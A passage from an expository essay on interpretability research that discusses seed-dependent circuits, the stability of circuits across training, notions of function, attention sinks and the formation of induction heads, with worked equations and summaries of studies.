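The misleading examples are pairs such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog", which share all their words though neither implies the other. The 12 MNLI models in the smaller cluster got fewer than one in ten of these right, behaving as if word order didn't matter. The models in the larger cluster did better but still failed on most of them, and tended to rely on a different shortcut that requires some sensitivity to grammar. The clusters therefore differ more in strategy than in overall quality, and the difference barely shows on ordinary examples.

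Saphra's evidence that some runs were trapped and not merely slow comes from the QQP models, which Juneja and colleagues compared at three stages of fine-tuning. Only models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. If the others were merely slow, models at the centre of the smaller cluster should have been drifting too. Unfortunately, the test used QQP, where the clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic examples, and not MNLI, where the gap is striking. The runs lasted only three passes through the data, so much longer training might still free the trapped models.

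The split is also less general than the MNLI figures might suggest. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one model. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but had longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters. When Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer alone before full fine-tuning, the clusters largely disappeared for BERT too. Training that layer alone has essentially one solution, so every run then began full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. The layer's random initial weights therefore probably had much to do with which strategy a model learned.

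In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a sharper division in models they trained from scratch. The task was to turn statements into questions, and two rules fitted the training examples. For the statement "The dog that has barked will sleep", moving the main auxiliary verb produces "Will the dog that has barked sleep?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Has the dog that barked will sleep?". The training questions never included a case like this, where the rules disagree, though other sentences in the data could favour one rule or the other.

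Zhao and colleagues trained each setup with 80 random seeds. In six-layer models, with 90 per cent of the sentences favouring the correct rule, most runs scored 100 per cent on the cases that separate the rules and some scored zero. They didn't trace any circuits, but a network that scores 100 per cent and one that scores zero on the same cases can't be carrying out the same computation. This is very clear support for premise 1, although the models were small and the language was artificial.

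Zhao and colleagues chose settings near the point at which an ability appears, where outcomes vary most. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that couldn't. One-layer models never could, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Their depth seems to explain why they lack the more general method, without any history of their training.

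Zhao and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomised its last attention layer and output layer and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the runs of the half-billion-weight version split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to give answers in the required form, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-weight version consistently scored about 25 per cent or higher. The split in the smaller version persisted when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss, so it wasn't an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. But the runs' losses on the training text formed one smooth group.

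The Qwen results suggest that such differences disappear as models grow, but the question-forming models showed the opposite trend. Those with three layers clustered around 70 per cent, apparently without mastering either rule. Only the larger ones learned a rule consistently, and their results then depended on which rule they had learned.

### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) present evidence for stability in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, looking for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and testing the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion. The four simple tasks were to pick the right name, a pronoun that suits a name, a year later than a given one, and a verb that agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint they estimated how much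 every connection mattered to a task, then kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

They tracked the algorithm itself for the first task, which is known as indirect object identification. Given "After Ann and Tom arrived, Ann handed the keys to", a model should prefer "Tom". In the Pythia models, this takes three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in some models heads that detect duplicates, register that "Ann" has occurred before.
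2. A second group, called S-inhibition heads, uses this information to steer later heads away from "Ann".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Tom" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant influence came from the heads that the algorithm assigns to it:

share = effect of ablating those heads ÷ effect of ablating all heads that could act on the same target

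Once the circuit had formed, the shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads in the last step. They stayed fairly steady for the rest of training, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

In Pythia-160M, the attention heads responsible for particular behaviours changed during training, while performance stayed about the same. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 acquired more of it. Someone who described only the final checkpoint would list the replacements and have no reason to suspect that other heads had previously performed the same functions.

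Some of the turnover may come from the method, since a head whose importance is close to the cut-off could enter and leave the estimated circuit without changing much. That wouldn't explain a head that loses its characteristic behaviour altogether. The sets of components were generally more stable in larger models, although the pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and average circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

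The evidence that the algorithm is stable also has limits. Tigges and colleagues worked out the three steps from the finished Pythia-160M and then looked for them elsewhere. This would reveal a model that had stopped using the algorithm, but with a share of 50 or 70 per cent, models may also reach the answer in ways the measure doesn't capture. The study varied the size of the models and not the seed. Each size still had its own random start, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes. But the models all came from one family and learned from the same data, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks could permit a wider range of algorithms.

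So for this task, premise 1 holds for the individual heads but has little support for the algorithm. The question-forming models show that this conclusion doesn't extend to every task.

### The same picture, drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that compute the same thing but were produced by very different procedures. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of each pixel, given by x, y and the distance from the centre d = √(x² + y²), and returning that pixel's colour. Plotting a single neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything that neuron does. Nothing comparable is possible for a language model, because nobody can run it on every input.

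One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred pictures. A program produced altered copies of existing networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and people chose which pictures to breed from. The search had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing its computation, and used gradient descent to train a conventional network to draw the same skull.

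The Picbreeder networks and the networks trained by gradient descent produced matching pictures, but their neurons differed. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a later study of such networks, reports that neurons in the Picbreeder networks often correspond to recognisable parts of a picture, and that changing one weight tends to alter the picture coherently. In the networks trained by gradient descent, the neurons show disorganised patchworks, and similar changes have incoherent effects.

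Two networks can draw the same symmetric face with different circuits. A bell-shaped function of x has the same value at x and −x, so one network can compute it once and use it to draw both sides. Changing that computation then changes both sides equally. Another network could compute each side separately. Kumar and colleagues call this second arrangement fractured, because it splits one regularity into unconnected pieces. They also call it entangled if changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective, including large ones, tend to develop such representations, and that these may harm their ability to generalise and to keep learning.

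The comparison doesn't test premise 1 as stated, because the training setups differed. It does show that networks with the same outputs can have different mechanisms. The outputs here match across the entire picture, whereas most comparisons between models can check agreement only on a sample of inputs. Having to draw a skull can't fully explain why the second network is so disorganised inside, because the tidier network draws the same skull.

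It is harder to say which part of the procedure made the difference. Picbreeder used human judgement, random mutation and networks that started small and grew, whereas the conventional network had a fixed architecture and was trained by gradient descent towards a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce fractured networks too, and think gradient descent might do better if it were used to search for novelty. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a version of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the people. Its skull network was much less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but its neurons did not correspond neatly to features such as an opening mouth. This single example suggests that some of the improvement does not require human choices.

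Applying the hypothesis to language models is a much larger step. Kumar and colleagues offer their picture-drawing networks as an analogy, describe the domain as a toy one and present the work as a position paper. The analogy may also fail because a network that only has to reproduce one picture gains nothing from treating the two sides of a face as instances of a single rule, whereas a language model has to predict a large and varied body of text and may achieve a lower loss by reusing what it has learned. That is also a conjecture, but experiments on picture-drawing networks can't settle it, and the well-organised examples in the later study of forgetting also come from Picbreeder.

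### Why the algorithm recurs and why its location varies

The nine Pythia-14M runs had the same architecture and objective, so neither explains why the most attentive head was in layer 3 in one run and layer 4 in another. Rivière and Trott propose looking for biases in the starting weights that lead heads to specialise differently. If someone found such a bias, they could alter it before training and see whether the head formed in a different layer.

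Features that stay the same across runs pose the reverse problem. The starting weights of one run can't explain why the attention rose between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all nine, or why models of several sizes identify indirect objects by the same three-step method. Knowing exactly how one run went would be of limited help, because an explanation has to rely on what the runs had in common, such as the data, the objective and the architecture, and show why their differences didn't matter.

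We need both kinds of explanation for the question-forming models. When the share of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10 per cent, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. But even when all the sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the other one. The data explain why the correct rule is common, but not why a particular run failed to learn it.

One reply to the argument from contingency is that such details are noise and need no explanation. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds already treat each seed's details as noise, usually without saying so. They also think a claim that a particular numbered neuron detects indirect objects is at the wrong level, and that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that doesn't vary. The reply is surely right about the numbering of heads,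 and it may be right about layers 3 and 4, since Rivière and Trott don't report that the two groups of runs handle new sentences differently.

The clusters of BERT classifiers differed in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary MNLI examples. Most people would dismiss that as noise, but they would be wrong, because the same clusters differed by 20 points on misleading examples. Whether a difference is noise depends on what else changes with it, and a researcher may not know that until someone devises the right test. Biderman and colleagues accept that high-level mechanisms can vary too, so they want systematic studies of variation as well as averages.

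Where the reply succeeds, it gives us a reason to stop asking about the circuit's location, but the circuit description still doesn't explain that location. The argument from contingency then applies only where training could have produced a different algorithm. The clearest examples so far are small networks, such as those that form questions or do modular addition, for which researchers have found more than one algorithm.

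## Does a circuit exist because of what it does?

A circuit's usefulness may not explain why training produced it rather than another circuit. For example, researchers can use ablation to test whether a head in the finished network copies the token after an earlier match. If it does, they can easily go on to write that the network learned the head in order to copy. That is a claim about training, and it may be false even if the head does copy.

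### Two meanings of "function"

People often make both claims by saying that copying is the head's function. Philosophers distinguish two notions of function. In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed that a component's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the system containing it. This causal-role function depends on how the system works now and on which capacity one wants to explain. For example, the heart's function is to pump when explaining circulation, but to make a noise when explaining how doctors detect a faulty valve.

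Most people would say the heart is for pumping blood, not for making a noise. Larry Wright tried to capture this in 1973 by proposing that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea into the theory of selected effects, on which a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise was incidental. On this theory, a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, so one can say it malfunctions, whereas on Cummins's account it has only stopped playing that role.

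In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against assuming that every trait has a selected effect. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangles between the arches that hold up the dome. A dome on round arches leaves such spaces anyway, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided animals into traits, thought up an advantage for each, and replaced any story that failed with another of the same kind. In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra makes a similar complaint about research on language models, comparing some accounts of selective neurons and grammatical attention patterns to just-so stories like "How the Leopard Got His Spots".

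A few philosophers have applied the selected effects theory to things that don't reproduce. Justin Garson's broader version of the theory also covers cases in which parts of one system compete and the more effective parts last longer, as may happen with connections between brain cells. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training can give a language model's internal states functions that concern the world, most clearly when engineers fine-tune the model on human preferences. Arguments like theirs work only if training resembles selection closely enough.

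### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

In gradient descent, each weight wᵢ changes at each step by

Δwᵢ = −η ∂L_B/∂wᵢ

where L_B is the loss on a batch, the small sample of data for that step. The derivative measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in wᵢ if every other weight kept its present value. The program doesn't build rival networks and keep the best one, as it would if it were selecting among variants. It calculates which small changes would help and makes them all at once.

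If the steps are small enough, the resulting change in the batch's loss is approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η Σᵢ (∂L_B/∂wᵢ)²

No term in this sum can raise the loss, so in a nearly trivial sense, every weight moves because its movement lowers the loss. This doesn't mean that a component exists because of what researchers later find it doing.

Suppose the network that computes y = abx starts with a = 2 and b = 0. The gradient for a is zero at first because changing a makes no difference while b is zero. Training raises b from 0 to 0.49 but a only from 2 to 2.06. The finished network needs both weights, but b's value came entirely from training and a's almost entirely from the random start. If both weights start at 0, neither ever moves, although changing both to 1 would solve the task. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed, so it doesn't reflect the benefit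 of a combination that helps only once every part is in place.

Plain gradient descent also has no means of clearing away what has become useless. If a component stops affecting the loss, its gradient is zero and its weights stay where they are. Weight decay changes this. When training with a penalty of (λ/2)Σwᵢ² has fully settled, every weight satisfies

∂L/∂wᵢ = −λwᵢ

which means that shrinking any nonzero weight slightly would raise the loss. Each surviving weight is then useful in a small way. But a useful neuron can have properties that contribute nothing to its usefulness, just as a heart makes a noise, and large networks usually stop training long before they settle.

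A closer match with selection occurs inside attention heads. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a head reduced to its essentials. It has a learned score aᵢ for each position i, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares of attention sᵢ that add up to 1. Each position also has a learned vector, and the head outputs the average of these vectors, weighted by attention. Let uᵢ measure how far position i's vector points in the direction that the task rewards, and let ū be the attention-weighted average of these values. Under gradient flow with a standard classification loss,

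aᵢ′ = γ sᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

uᵢ′ = γ k sᵢ

where k is a positive constant and γ is positive but shrinks as the loss falls. Varre and colleagues point out the resemblance to the replicator equation, which biologists use for a type whose share of a population is xᵢ and whose fitness is fᵢ:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

In both cases, whatever is above average gains at the expense of the rest. The second equation for the head adds feedback: a position that receives more attention also improves faster. Suppose two positions start with equal attention and u values of 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.15, so the first position's score rises and the second's falls. The first then has more attention, so its u grows faster and its lead widens. Varre and colleagues prove that all the attention eventually goes to the position that began with the largest u.

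The task didn't require a single winner, since two positions with equal attention could have produced the same output. The result looks like survival of the fittest because the winner contributed more than its rival, but it did so only because its random starting values gave it a small lead. With a squared-error loss, learning stops sooner and the concentration is only partial. The proof also assumes that the gradient always points along the target direction, which may not hold in a full transformer.

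For an induction head to exist because it lowered the loss, an earlier version of the head must already have copied a little, and that copying must have lowered the loss on the batches used at that point in training. The resulting gradients must also have strengthened or preserved the head, so that without this benefit it would not have formed or would have faded. The finished network need not depend on the head, which may be one of several redundant copies. A head that the network now depends on may not meet these conditions, if it formed for another reason and later layers came to use it.

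### Class-selective neurons

In networks that classify images, some neurons respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. A neuron that responds mainly to cats looks like a cat detector, and it is tempting to conclude that the network learned it in order to recognise cats. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the usual index of selectivity is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

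where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. One that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Several teams had deleted selective neurons from finished networks and found that accuracy often hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, thought that this could not settle whether networks need to learn selectivity. Deleting a neuron shows only what happens to a network that trained with the neuron in place, and redundancy can hide even that. So they intervened during training, by adding a term to the loss:

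loss = classification loss − α × (average SI)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained three image classifiers, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They did not penalise or reward selectivity in the output layer, because that layer has to be selective.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | cut from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
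| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | cut from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | cut by a factor of 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | cut by a factor of about 20 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | cut by a factor of 10 | fell by about 1% |

Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity did harm even at the lowest strength they tried, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. They also checked whether the penalty on selectivity had merely moved it from single neurons into combinations of neurons. They searched for the most selective combinations in each layer, and these also became less selective as the penalty grew.

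Ordinary training therefore produces more selectivity than these networks need, and in one case enough to do harm, so it is puzzling that selectivity appears at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an explanation in how selectivity changes during training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three of the network's four groups of layers, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last group, next to the output.

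Ranadive and colleagues then deleted neurons at different stages of training. In two of the first three groups, deleting selective neurons clearly did more damage early in training than late, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. They conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestigial. They speculate that early in training a network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together. In support, they found that the activations of early and late layers are very similar at first and much less so later.

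To test causation, they applied the same kind of penalty as Leavitt and Morcos, with α = −20, to the first three groups of layers. Networks that had the penalty from the beginning did much worse than ordinary ones. Networks did almost as well as ordinary ones when the penalty began at epoch 5, and only slightly worse than that when it began at epoch 1, so the harm came from applying it during the first epoch.

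The experiments don't establish that early selectivity is essential to successful training, though Ranadive and colleagues take them as evidence that it is. Deleting neurons at random from those three groups did more damage than deleting selective ones at every stage, including the early peak, so the network never relied most on the selective neurons. The penalty was also so strong that it could have disturbed an untrained network in ways that have little to do with selectivity. At α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the classification loss of a network that guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). And when the researchers switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network had caught up by epoch 20. It may have gone through its selective phase late, but that would mean the phase didn't have to come first.

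Calling this selectivity "vestigial" also needs more support. If the selectivity in a finished network is left over from the early peak, preventing the peak and later lifting the penalty should leave the network less selective. Accuracy curves can't show whether that happens.

Someone who had only the finished ResNet-50 could still have learned from ablation that the network barely depends on the class detectors in its early layers, even though their activations make them look useful. But the finished network can't show whether these neurons were always superfluous, used to matter, or became selective as a side effect of something else. The rise and fall across checkpoints makes it more plausible that they used to matter.

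Biderman and colleagues slightly overstate this case when they cite it as one in which selective neurons proved harmful and their history explained why. Reducing selectivity raised accuracy in one of the three networks that Leavitt and Morcos studied, and the history that Ranadive and colleagues propose is about why selectivity appears, not why reducing it can help.

### Attention sinks

Many attention heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three models of about a billion weights, in which such heads make up 52 to 81 per cent of all attention heads. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks develop during pretraining, even in small models, and that they may add nothing to the information a head passes on. There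 are good arguments that sinks are useful, although they could easily be taken for a by-product.

One argument starts from the softmax function, which makes a head's shares of attention add up to 1 and keeps each share above zero. A head that has nothing to contribute must therefore still attend to something. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), an early and influential explanation is that heads get around this by attending to a token, the sink, from which they take almost nothing, which in effect switches them off.

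Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, wherever a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. Attention heads in trained models do similar things. For example, one in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

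The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head, at positions without a trigger, gives some fixed share of its attention to ordinary tokens. Its output there can be close to zero only if its value matrix maps those tokens to nearly zero, but then it can't output their average at the trigger. Only the first token, which carries no content in this task, can take the spare attention without disturbing the output. As a one-layer model's error approaches zero, the first token's share must therefore approach 1 at every position without a trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also shows that ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, can solve the task without any sink, and small trained models of both kinds were consistent with these results.

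Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, propose another benefit. Attention blends information from different positions, and over many layers it can blend too much. Attending to the first token limits this blending.

Varre and colleagues argue instead that sinks can form without being needed. Researchers have also suggested that sinks help a head add the same vector at every position, but a head could do this by spreading its attention over many tokens. In Varre and colleagues' simplified model, every position still ends up attending to the same token, the one that happened to have the best starting value. They also trained small transformers on a classification task in which any single token is enough to determine the answer, so any pattern of attention would work. Changing one token often reversed the prediction of a model with one layer and one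 head, which suggests that the model had concentrated its attention anyway. Adding heads and layers made the models less vulnerable to such changes.

These positions are compatible, since a sink may be indispensable for one task and a by-product in another. The important question is which one explains the sinks in real language models, and the best-known experiment can't settle it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks don't form in models of up to a billion weights if sigmoid attention without normalisation replaces softmax. Ran-Milo would expect this because the heads no longer have spare attention to dispose of, and Varre and colleagues would expect it because the positions no longer compete for shares of a fixed total.

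A more telling experiment would keep softmax but give each head another way to contribute nothing. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) comes close. It compares ordinary models of the Pythia-410M design with models that have a gate after the attention step, which can turn down a head's output wherever the head is attending. During training, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers of the ordinary models but stayed much lower throughout in the gated ones. This favours the off-switch explanation, because attention shares still had to add up to 1 in both. The result isn't decisive, since a gate also changes the gradients that reach the attention scores.

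*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks completely from a finished model makes it worse, while weakening them moderately makes it better. So sinks seem to play some useful role now, though perhaps not at full strength. But the rest of the model trained with the sinks in place and may have come to depend on them whatever their origin, the objection Leavitt and Morcos raised against ablation. Models that never had sinks don't settle the matter either. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) discusses Softpick, an attention function that needs no sink and nearly matches softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones. Softpick's inventors attributed this gap to attention heads that die rather than to the lack of a sink.

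Some work on the "origin" of sinks examines where they arise as an input passes through a trained model, rather than when they arose in training. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B the sink appears suddenly around layer 2, just where the first token's representation becomes unusually large. But the order in which sinks form during training can differ from the order of the layers. In OLMoE, a model covered by *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, the first sinks appeared in layers 7 to 13 after 0.39 per cent of training, and layer 2 had none until about halfway through.

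### Features in networks that never trained

Some structure is present before training starts, so it cannot have arisen because it was useful during training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time (32 in most of their experiments). Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to a concept.

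The dictionaries contain thousands of patterns, so researchers often have a language model describe them. It reads passages in which a pattern is active and writes an explanation. A model then uses that explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages activate the pattern. The more often it is right, the higher the pattern's interpretability score.

Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to versions of the same models with random weights. The random versions were either the published checkpoints from step 0, before any training, or models given fresh random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and the gap was narrower in larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model new random noise in place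 of each token's usual code, and its scores fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests that the structure comes at least partly from the input. A random network still receives the same code each time a given token appears, and multiplying that code by random weights scrambles it without destroying it. An autoencoder can therefore find patterns that respond to particular tokens, and such patterns are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also use toy models to show that random layers may make sparse structure more pronounced, but they leave open how much this contributes.

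Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each pattern's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random models, patterns stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less specific in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Sparse autoencoders may therefore find some things that training produced, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise. But their study shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a network learned the features, let alone that it learned them because they were useful.

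A network might still use a feature that was there at the start of training. Later layers could come to rely on it, and the gradients could then preserve it, much as the network that started at (2, 0) kept its value of a. In that case, the feature's usefulness would explain why it survived but not why it first appeared.

### Removing the benefit

If a structure exists because of some benefit, it should fail to form, or fade, when training goes ahead without that benefit. Ranadive and colleagues instead removed selectivity and measured how accuracy changed, as other researchers have done with syntactic attention in a language model. Experiments of that kind can show that a structure helps, but not that it formed because it helps, since a network may benefit from something that would have formed anyway.

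The gated models are closer to the right test because the gate removes much of a head's need for a sink. The sinks shrank in those models. In the classification task of Varre and colleagues, concentrated attention apparently formed even though it had no advantage from the start. To test an induction head this way, one could train a model on text in which what followed a token earlier doesn't help predict what follows it later. If the head still formed, predicting repeated text could not be the reason.

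It is hard to isolate a single cause with such tests. Replacing softmax removed two possible causes of attention sinks at once, and most changes to an architecture will have similar side effects. Narrow changes to the data or the objective are safer. Even then, a structure that survives may exist because of a second benefit that nobody thought to remove.

Researchers who describe circuits can accept all of this without changing their work, because a causal-role claim doesn't depend on a circuit's history. For example, Ran-Milo proved that ReLU attention can work without a sink by constructing a suitable network directly instead of training one. Every part of that network contributes to solving the task, as ablation could confirm, even though no part was selected.

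A causal-role claim must identify a capacity and show that the component contributes to it. The features that Heap and colleagues found in random transformers don't meet this requirement, because a random transformer predicts text so badly that it has no capacity for them to contribute to. We can learn this by testing the network as it is, without asking where its features came from.

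## How does training assemble a circuit? The case of induction heads

Researchers have studied how induction heads form by comparing checkpoints, changing the architecture and the data, and supplying parts of the circuit ready-made to see how quickly the network learned the rest. The formation of induction heads has probably been studied more than that of any other circuit, so they are a good case for seeing what explaining a circuit's origin adds to describing its mechanism.

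### A short window early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The difference hardly changed for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights.

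Heads that pass the repetition test appeared during the same window, and the models' errors changed as you would expect from an induction circuit. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" twice. One-layer models, which can't form an induction circuit, showed no such change.

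All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, showed all the models on a given dataset the same text in the same order, and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, compared with 200 for each small one. They found no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay that would explain the timing, and small models trained only on books went through the same change. But they admit that the window may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. That would let several other mechanisms form at the same time as induction heads, and some of those might also contribute to in-context learning.

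They also intervened in two ways. In small models, they ablated individual heads at successive checkpoints, and found that in models without MLPs nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads from the start of the window onwards. This shows what the heads did at each checkpoint, not why they formed. For the other intervention, they changed the architecture before training. Each head computed its key for position j as

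new kⱼ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁

where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A key could now include information about the previous token, which normally requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

Olsson and colleagues ran this experiment to show that in-context learning depends on induction heads, and they rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. The experiment is also evidence about how the heads form. If the change comes sooner when a model doesn't need a previous-token head, part of the delay in ordinary models came from having to learn two heads that work together.

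### Why needing two parts causes a delay

The two-weight network, y = abx, shows how this can happen. Suppose both weights start at 0.01, so that their product s = ab starts at 0.0001. The equations for a′ and b′ give

s′ = a′b + ab′ = (a² + b²)(1 − s)

and since a and b stay equal, a² + b² = 2s, so

s′ = 2s(1 − s)

The time the product takes to get from its starting value s₀ to one half is

t = ½ ln((1 − s₀)/s₀) = ½ ln 9,999 ≈ 4.6

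If we hold b at 1, its final value, from the beginning, then a′ = 1 − a, and the product reaches one half after ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.7 time units.

| Time | Loss when both weights learn | Loss when b is held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.462 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.297 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.049 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

Nearly all of the difference is in how long the product takes to reach 0.1, which is 3.5 time units when both weights learn and only 0.1 when b is already in place. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 2.2 units in both cases. While b is tiny, changing a hardly affects the output, so the gradient for a is tiny too, and likewise for b while a is tiny. Both weights grow from the first moment, at first by a constant proportion per unit of time, but the loss curve stays flat while their product is too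 small to reduce the loss noticeably. A sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't mean that the parts changed suddenly.

If the weights start at 0.001 instead, the wait grows from 4.6 to 6.9 time units, but the network still ends at (1, 1), so the final weights don't show how long it was stuck. Adding a third weight lengthens the wait far more. For y = abcx with all three weights starting at 0.01, the product takes about 99 time units to reach one half. Holding any one of the weights at 1 reduces this to 4.6.

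The product of three numbers is only an analogy for an induction circuit, so experiments are needed to test whether the circuit's parts depend on each other in a similar way.

### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment on two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input consisted of two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label, so the right answer for A 0 B 1 A is 0. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, and the standard setup used 50 characters and five labels. Because the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, a network could not succeed by memorising each character's label.

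The loss first levelled off when the network was guessing between the two labels it had been shown, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy instead of the 20 per cent expected from guessing among all five. Then the loss fell sharply, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent, and the second-layer heads became induction heads. The network also handled characters and label pairs that were not in its training data.

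Singh and colleagues divided the circuit's work into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current position of the residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, its key and the content to be copied (its value) from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches the query with the right key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

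Their method, clamping, is what we did to b. They held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training and watched how the rest of the network learned. For these experiments, they left only one second-layer head active. To clamp everything involved in matching, for example, they made that head give all its attention to the correct label from the first step.

| Computations supplied from the start | What the network still had to learn | What the loss did |
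|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Long plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | Matching in layer 2, and copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
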